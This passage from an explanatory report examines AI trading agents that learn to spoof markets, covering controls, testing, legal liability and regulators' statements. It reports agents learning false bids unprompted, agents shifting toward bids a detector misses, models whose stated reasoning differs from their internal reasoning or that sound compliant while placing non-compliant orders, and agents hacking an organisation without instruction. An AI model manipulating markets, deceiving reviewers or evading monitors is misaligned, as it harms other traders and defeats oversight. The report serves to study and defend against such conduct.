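| Batch auction, 200 traders | 6,417 | 6,739 | −20,796 |

The spoofer probably lost so much because a batch can contain enough sell orders to fill a large false bid. When traders in the larger markets could choose their strategy, 18% to 29% of them settled on spoofing under continuous trading, and none did in the auctions.

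A spoofer who ignored the losses still reduced the share of possible gains from trade that the auctions achieved, from 75–80% to 60–63%. Ordinary traders earned more on average, however, so how harmful the spoofer was depends on the measure used. The spoofing rule came from research on continuous markets, and an agent that trained in the auction itself might find a strategy that works better there. Liu and colleagues accept that spoofing may be profitable in both kinds of market.

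Batching makes honest traders wait without knowing whether they will trade, two drawbacks that *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) emphasises. Several European venues already run batch auctions, but alongside continuous trading, so a spoofer can still use the continuous book. In April 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, asked for evidence on the growth of these auctions and on whether the current market structure sets prices efficiently.

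### Limits on what an agent may send

Trading firms can stop an order before it reaches any exchange. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to block orders beyond set limits on price, value and volume, and to limit how many messages they send. In February, ESMA (2026) published non-binding guidance on how national regulators should supervise these controls. Under the guidance, firms should apply the limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, because a faulty program could otherwise keep sending small orders without end.

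These limits are mainly meant to stop errors, and they cap the size of an order whether it is real or false. In its guidance, ESMA also considers it good practice for firms to measure, during the trading day, how much their own orders move the market and to adjust the limits accordingly. This could be more useful against manipulation.

Nandi and colleagues estimated how much limits hinder an honest agent by running 1,680 simulated sessions with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. As a market maker, Sonnet completed about 15% less two-way trading under the stricter limits. All the alerts in these sessions came from a model trading with itself. The limits made that impossible, so the absence of alerts under them was poor evidence of good conduct. A reminder about conduct in the prompt reduced Sonnet's alerts, but it made Haiku trade less with no measurable benefit.

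A firm can also tailor the limits to the agent's job. An agent that has to sell 100,000 shares has little need to place buy orders, so the firm can forbid them, which would prevent the spoof described earlier. A market maker's agent has to trade on both sides, so the firm can't restrict it this way.

### Testing before deployment

EU rules also require firms to test trading algorithms before using them, partly to avoid facilitating market abuse, and to test them again after any material change. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt a firm to consider retesting. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody tested. An agent that learns during live trading is constantly changing, so the simplest way to comply is probably to freeze it while it trades and test each retrained version before release.

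Mizuta's experiment suggests that manipulation may not appear in a test on past prices, so the firm needs a simulated market whose traders respond to the agent's orders. Ideally, this market would differ from the one the agent trained in.

The firm can then run the agent twice, once with traders who react to its orders and once with traders who ignore them. An honest agent selling a large holding should usually do worse when others react, because its own selling lowers the price it gets. If the agent instead earns $200 a day when the others ignore it and $900 when they react, the extra $700 comes from influencing them, and the firm should find out how before it lets the agent trade. The test can miss manipulation if the simulated traders react less than real ones do.

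### Penalties in the training reward

A firm can also try to train the agent not to manipulate. Tsaknaki and colleagues call for careful design of rewards for this reason. In the Q-learning example, the agent valued the false bid at $23.76 and an honest offer at $12, so a penalty of more than $11.76 for each false bid would make the honest offer more valuable to it. If the program that applies the penalty detects only half of the false bids, the penalty has to exceed $23.52. If it also wrongly penalises one honest order in a hundred, each honest order loses a modest average of about 24 cents.

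The calculation assumes that the program keeps recognising half of the false bids. During training, the agent will tend to shift towards the false bids that the program misses, as Byrd's guided agents may have done, and this lowers the average penalty. The firm therefore needs to test the finished agent separately.

This remedy also applies only to agents the firm trains itself. A firm that rents a language model can't change the reward used to train it, and instructions in a prompt are a weak substitute. Ren and colleagues report that in *ReguSim*, models that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not always place compliant orders. *ReguSim* can't test for spoofing, though, because it has no order book and fills every accepted order at the current price.

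A more reliable arrangement separates the agent from the authority to trade. Ren and colleagues describe one design in which the agent can only propose an order, and ordinary software checks the agent's mandate and any approvals before authorising that exact trade. In a small test, this software accepted all 8 valid requests and none of the 36 unauthorised ones, while an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20 of the unauthorised requests. A false bid could still pass if it fell within the agent's mandate, though the firm would have a record of it.

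### Records of what the agent knew and did

If an agent bids for 300 lots and cancels after selling 20, the exchange's records contain both actions but not the reason for them. Ren and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs five things to reconstruct a decision:

- the information the agent used, with the time it arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- the purpose and authorisation behind the order
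- the version and settings of the model
- any human approval or intervention

The most complete of the reviewed studies recorded three of the five. It would also help to keep a reinforcement learning agent's estimates for each action, because a reviewer could then check whether the agent stood to gain from having the bid filled.

The stated reasoning is the easiest of the five to collect and the least trustworthy. When six leading language models traded real money in a public contest, each order came with a justification. But in one test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. A reviewer who reads that an agent "wanted to buy" should check that claim against the orders.

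A reviewer can also check by rerunning the decision. In one study that Ren and colleagues cite, researchers reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models repeated their decisions only 50% to 96% of the time, so a single rerun proves little. Smaller models were almost perfectly consistent but gave the right answer only 20% to 42% of the time. With the exact model version and inputs, a reviewer can run the decision many times and compare how often the agent places the large bid when it has something to sell and when it doesn't. This may no longer be possible if the supplier has since updated the model.

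Existing laws don't clearly require firms to keep all this. American brokers must store electronic records so that any alteration leaves a trace. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't currently list algorithmic trading as high-risk. Ren and colleagues point out that neither law settles whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as records. A firm may therefore have a record of every order but be unable to explain why its agent placed them.

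Good records cost honest traders little beyond storage and staff time, and they don't widen spreads as a minimum resting time or a cancellation charge does. But agents make far more decisions than people can review. Ren and colleagues propose a second AI agent that can read the records but not change them, with a person signing off on its findings. It could start with the accounts that exchange surveillance has already flagged.

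All of these internal controls require a firm with the staff to run them. Few of the Robinhood customers who have opened agent accounts are likely to test an agent in a simulated market or archive its prompts. If one of those agents starts to manipulate a thinly traded share, the first sign will probably be in its orders.

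## Who is responsible when no person intended the manipulation?

A hypothetical trading firm trains a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated market, rewards it only for profit, and then lets it trade on a real exchange. Over 50 trading days, the agent makes 10,000 sales, each helped by a large bid that it cancels immediately afterwards. It earns an extra $40 per sale, or $400,000 in total. Nobody at the firm asked for this or knew about it.

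If a trader had planned the same orders, the authorities could pursue the trader for spoofing and the firm for the trader's conduct. When no person planned them, the outcome depends on which law the authorities use and how careful the firm was.

### Intent

The American ban on spoofing in futures markets applies only if the trader intends to cancel the order before it trades. Coscia told his programmer what he wanted, but the engineers in this case wanted a profitable agent and had no intentions about any particular bid, so a charge of spoofing would probably fail. Criminal fraud charges would fail too, because they require fraudulent intent.

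The Restatement of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The firm therefore can't claim that somebody else placed the orders. But a tool has no state of mind that a court could attribute to the firm, so under this approach a prosecutor can't prove the firm's intent by arguing that the trading agent had it.

The Singapore contract case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how a court might look for a state of mind behind a program. A fault on a crypto exchange led a market maker's program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the market maker must have known the price was a mistake. The court considered what the programmer had known and believed, found no such knowledge, and ruled against the exchange. It emphasised that the program was deterministic,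 so the same inputs always produced the same output. The programmer of a learning agent may know nothing about its strategy, so the same test would clear almost any firm whose agent had learned to spoof.

The firm's position changes once someone there learns what the agent is doing. If on day 20 the exchange asks about the large bids and the firm lets the agent continue, a prosecutor could argue that the managers intended the cancellations from then on. The remaining 30 of the 50 days produced $240,000 of the profit.

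Deliberate ignorance is not a safe defence either. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. But a firm that never considered the possibility of spoofing does not meet this test.

### Recklessness

A firm can be liable for recklessness under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and the CFTC's similar rule for futures, Rule 180.1, so the CFTC doesn't have to rely on the spoofing ban. Under either rule, the firm's carelessness would have to be extreme and the danger of misleading other traders obvious.

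A firm that ignored the exchange's question would probably meet that description, but one that tested the agent against simulated traders, reviewed its orders and found nothing wrong would not. The hardest case is a firm that never tested for manipulation.

Such a firm could have argued in 2020 that nobody had seen an agent learn to spoof. That argument is weaker now that Byrd has published an example and central bankers have repeatedly warned about learned manipulation. Each new warning makes the danger more obvious and recklessness easier to prove. However, spoofing by one agent in a simulation doesn't prove that another will spoof on an exchange. A court might therefore call the firm's failure to test negligent rather than reckless, and negligence is not enough under either rule.

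The regulator may also have trouble finding anyone who was reckless. An engineer might know that the agent often cancels large bids but not why this matters, while a compliance officer might know the law but never have seen the agent's orders. Many American courts are reluctant to combine what different employees knew into one guilty state of mind for the company.

### Failure to supervise

A charge of poor supervision avoids most of these problems. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires most firms registered with the agency to supervise their trading business diligently. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to spoof, or even that anyone broke another rule. It could cite the missing test or alerts that nobody read. SEC rules also require brokers with direct access to an exchange to control the orders they send.

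The main weakness is that these duties don't cover everyone. A firm that trades futures only with its own money may not have to register with the CFTC. In 2015 the agency proposed to register more of these firms and regulate how they test their algorithms, but it withdrew the plan in 2020.

Under British law, the FCA can also penalise an individual senior manager at a bank or investment firm if a breach occurs in the manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Jonathan Hall (2024) took a strict view of this responsibility in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Managers often rely on a simplified explanation of a complex model. Hall argued that if the model behaves differently from the explanation, the manager is responsible for the difference, because the manager could have chosen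 a simpler model.

Careful firms would still avoid liability, as they should under a law about carelessness, but the careful firm in this example would also keep the $400,000.

### Strict liability

The Commodity Exchange Act makes a firm liable for what its employees and agents do within the scope of their work, however carefully it supervised them. This lets the CFTC charge a bank for its traders' spoofing. The rule doesn't cover manipulation that no person intended, because the firm is liable only for another person's violation, and none of its employees committed one.

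Lawmakers could go further and make firms liable for any false order their software sends, so regulators would no longer have to prove what anyone knew. But the penalties would have to be large to make firms more careful.

Suppose a test costs $50,000 and reduces the chance that an agent will learn to spoof from 20% to 5%. If it does spoof, it earns $400,000, and the authorities have a one-in-four chance of catching it. The test is worth its cost to the firm only if

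0.15 × (0.25 × F − $400,000) > $50,000,

where F is the total payment if the authorities catch the agent. F would have to exceed about $2.9 million, or more than seven times the gain. JPMorgan paid about five times its gains and Tower Research about six.

A duty to test is easier to enforce. Skipping the test saves the firm $50,000 and adds 0.15 × $400,000, or $60,000, to its expected profit from spoofing, for a total gain of $110,000. If inspectors visit one firm in five, a fine of just over $550,000 for skipping the test makes testing worthwhile, even if the authorities never catch an agent spoofing.

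### European law and the effect of an order

A regulator would have the strongest case against the careful firm under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. The part of Article 12 on false or misleading signals doesn't mention the trader's state of mind, so the regulator could argue that 10,000 large bids that vanished after a sale gave such signals, whatever the firm knew. When setting the penalty, the regulator would still have to consider how responsible the firm was. A criminal case would be much harder in countries that require intent.

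A case like the benchmark experiment would also be easier to bring under Article 12 than under a spoofing ban, because Article 12 covers genuine trades that secure an artificial price.

Intent still matters in Britain, because the courts treat an ordinary offer as a false signal only if the person making it did not mean to trade. With a learning agent, a court would more likely consider what the agent was set to do with the order, and whether it would have left the bid in place as a seller approached, than whether a person meant to trade on that order. A regulator could say that the order was false because arguably nobody meant to trade on it, but that reasoning would also make every honest order from the same agent false.

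The table shows how each route would probably work against three versions of the firm. These judgments are based on the rules, not on decided cases.

| Route | Firm that ignored the exchange's question | Firm that never tested | Careful firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| American spoofing ban | Possible for later orders | Fails | Fails |
| Recklessness rules | Likely to succeed | Uncertain | Fails |
| Failure to supervise, if the duty applies | Likely to succeed | Likely to succeed | Fails |
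| Liability for an employee's violation | Possible if an employee let it continue | Fails | Fails |
| Article 12 in the EU | Likely to succeed | Likely to succeed | Possible |

### How large is the gap?

Several legal scholars think current law is inadequate. Yesha Yadav argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that algorithmic trading undermines all three usual standards of liability. Intent is hard to find in software that behaves unpredictably. Negligence is hard to judge when even careful firms make errors, and strict liability can punish firms for errors they could not have prevented.

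Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argued in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that the opaque strategies of self-learning traders can defeat legal tests of intent and causation. Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg and their co-authors raised a similar concern after their agents learned to move a benchmark without being told to.

The opposing view is that regulators don't need to find intent in the software, because people choose, test and supervise it. Jonathan Hall supports this view in his speech, saying that regulators already hold trading managers to conduct rules and that managers must ensure their algorithms comply. He holds the manager responsible whether people or software run the trading desk.

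The table supports this reply for careless firms, at least where a duty to supervise applies. The critics are right about careful firms in America, about criminal cases, and that intent-based laws can discourage firms from testing their agents for manipulation. A firm that never runs such a test can say it didn't know, but it loses that defense if it runs one and finds that most of the agent's profit comes from misleading other traders. The duty to supervise corrects this incentive only if regulators check whether firms run these tests, and the CFTC now has fewer staff to do so.

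### Substitutes for intent

In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* (September 2026), Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, discussed how OpenAI's agents had hacked another organisation without human instruction. He asked how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets. Many manipulation laws require scienter, a guilty state of mind, and Hall asked whether anything could substitute for it when no person is behind the crime.

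One possible substitute for intent is the agent's own estimate of its gains, which García Arenas's test for spoofing uses. If the agent estimated a $24 gain from an unfilled bid and a $50 loss from a filled one, the bid was useful to it only as a signal. The court would need the estimates from the moment the agent placed the bid, because news can make an honest market maker unwilling to trade a second later.

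This would be better evidence of purpose than prosecutors usually have about a person. But it depends on the firm's records, and a trading agent built on a language model may not produce such estimates. The test also misses manipulation in which the agent does better if its large order is filled, as sometimes happened in the Nasdaq study by Cartea and colleagues.

Another option is to define recklessness in advance. A rule could treat a firm as reckless if it deploys a profit-seeking agent without certain tests and the agent later manipulates the market. Firms would know which tests to run, and to prove recklessness, regulators would need to show only that a firm had skipped one. The drawback is that firms might run the required tests and do nothing more, even when they had other reasons to worry.

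A third option is to separate repayment from punishment. Any firm whose agent spoofed would give up the profit, but only a careless or dishonest firm would also pay a penalty. This seems fairest to the careful firm, which has no good claim to money that its false orders took from other traders. Repayment alone gives firms little reason to prevent spoofing, though, because they keep the profit whenever nobody catches the agent. It would therefore have to accompany a duty to test.

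### When the agent belongs to a customer

Responsibility is harder to assign when a small investor uses the agent. Suppose a customer tells a language model to sell 2,000 shares for the best price it can get, and the model places false bids to attract buyers. The customer didn't intend to spoof and has no professional duty to supervise trading. It would be hard to call the customer reckless for giving an ordinary instruction to a product that a large broker had approved.

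Robinhood states in its terms for customers' own agents that it doesn't supervise them. American brokers still have legal duties to supervise their business and report suspicious trading, and a contract with a customer can't remove these duties. A broker that ignored repeated alerts about one account would find it hard to defend itself, but if several customers' agents manipulated a market together, each account might look innocent on its own.

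The language model's developer may know the least about the trade, since it doesn't choose the shares or hold the account. But if the same model spoofs for thousands of customers, the developer may be the only party that can fix the cause. Holding only customers responsible would put the burden on the people least able to prevent the spoofing.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also identified unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation when automated transactions by customers' agents go wrong. Firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

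### Warnings from the Bank of England

The Bank's warnings have become more specific since 2024. In his speech that year, Jonathan Hall imagined a trading agent called "Flo" that profits by predicting other traders' behaviour. It might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits and start to amplify shocks. This behaviour would appear only when a shock arrived, so its owners might not notice it beforehand. Hall stressed that he was describing a possible future and speaking for himself.

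He proposed training such agents on the regulator's rule book and suggested that regulators or exchanges could require this. Firms would have to keep reinforcing the rules and test whether an agent valued compliance itself or had only learned to avoid getting caught. The test matters for liability because without it, a firm could present the training as proof of good supervision while its agent concealed the same conduct.

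In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that models might learn to profit from periods of stress and help cause them, and that they might manipulate markets without their managers' knowledge. Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time.

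Parliament's Treasury Committee still thought the Bank was too passive. In a letter published in April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, denied that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). She said the Bank was running simulations and working with other countries' authorities on trading agents.

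In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026) said that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything agents do. She said more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. She also compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). She said a human must be responsible for the models.

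Breeden's two positions are compatible. A manager can be responsible for an agent without approving each order, as the head of a trading desk is responsible for traders whose orders nobody checks in advance. But the manager then needs other ways to control the agent, such as limits, tests and alerts.

In November 2026 Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as further evidence that agents are difficult to align and control, individually and in groups.

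The committee still considers agent use limited in the most important financial functions. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of full-survey respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, so they don't show how many of the agents trade. But the agent in the invented case wouldn't need broad autonomy, only permission to place and cancel orders within ordinary size limits.

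None of these statements changes anyone's legal duties. The Bank has also contributed to the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. The Board is an international body, and its recommendations are not legally binding either.

### The American futures regulator

In September the CFTC (2026) announced public roundtables on new financial technology. The first, on 28 October, included a session on whether and how the agency's rules should apply when agents trade on someone's behalf. The agenda listed topics for discussion, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

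The present framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and its role. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Michael Selig, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on its owner's cryptocurrency and spends them on groceries. He asked who would be responsible for such an agent's actions, whether its developer should have to register, and how regulators could identify the customer behind a trade. He also said agents could benefit small traders by giving them risk-management tools that only institutions have now.

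At the forum, Selig promised a "grounded" approach that would take account of the risks and asked the industry for feedback, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. A chairman's remarks don't create rules, as a legal note by Charltons Quantum pointed out about other comments by Selig. For now, the CFTC would have to pursue the invented firm under existing law.

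### Kill switches

A kill switch lets a person stop an agent and cancel its orders. EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately. Jonathan Hall argued that trading algorithms need a kill switch alongside internal loss limits and human oversight, because training can't remove every risk.

Breeden raised the possibility of a broader guardrail that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is studying this with the Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Their Project Logos uses simulated markets in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. The research is meant to show which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many agents make the same trades at once, and which safeguards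 would help. American exchanges already have a simpler safeguard, which pauses share trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day.

Stopping only the agents could make a crisis worse, because honest agents supply many of the orders that other people trade with. In the invented order book at the start, buyers want 600 shares at $20.01 and 700 at $20.00. If agents placed the orders for all but 100 shares at each price, a kill switch would leave buyers for only 200 shares at those two prices. Someone selling 500 shares would then have to sell 300 of them at $19.99 instead of selling all 500 at $20.01. Pausing the whole market avoids this problem, but it also stops people who urgently need to trade.

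A kill switch is also poorly suited to manipulation that is hard to notice. The agent in the invented case earns an extra $8,000 a day from spoofing without causing a crash or large loss that would alarm anyone. The switch becomes useful once an alert raises suspicion. If the firm's managers then leave the agent running, they will find it much harder to argue that nobody intended what it did next.
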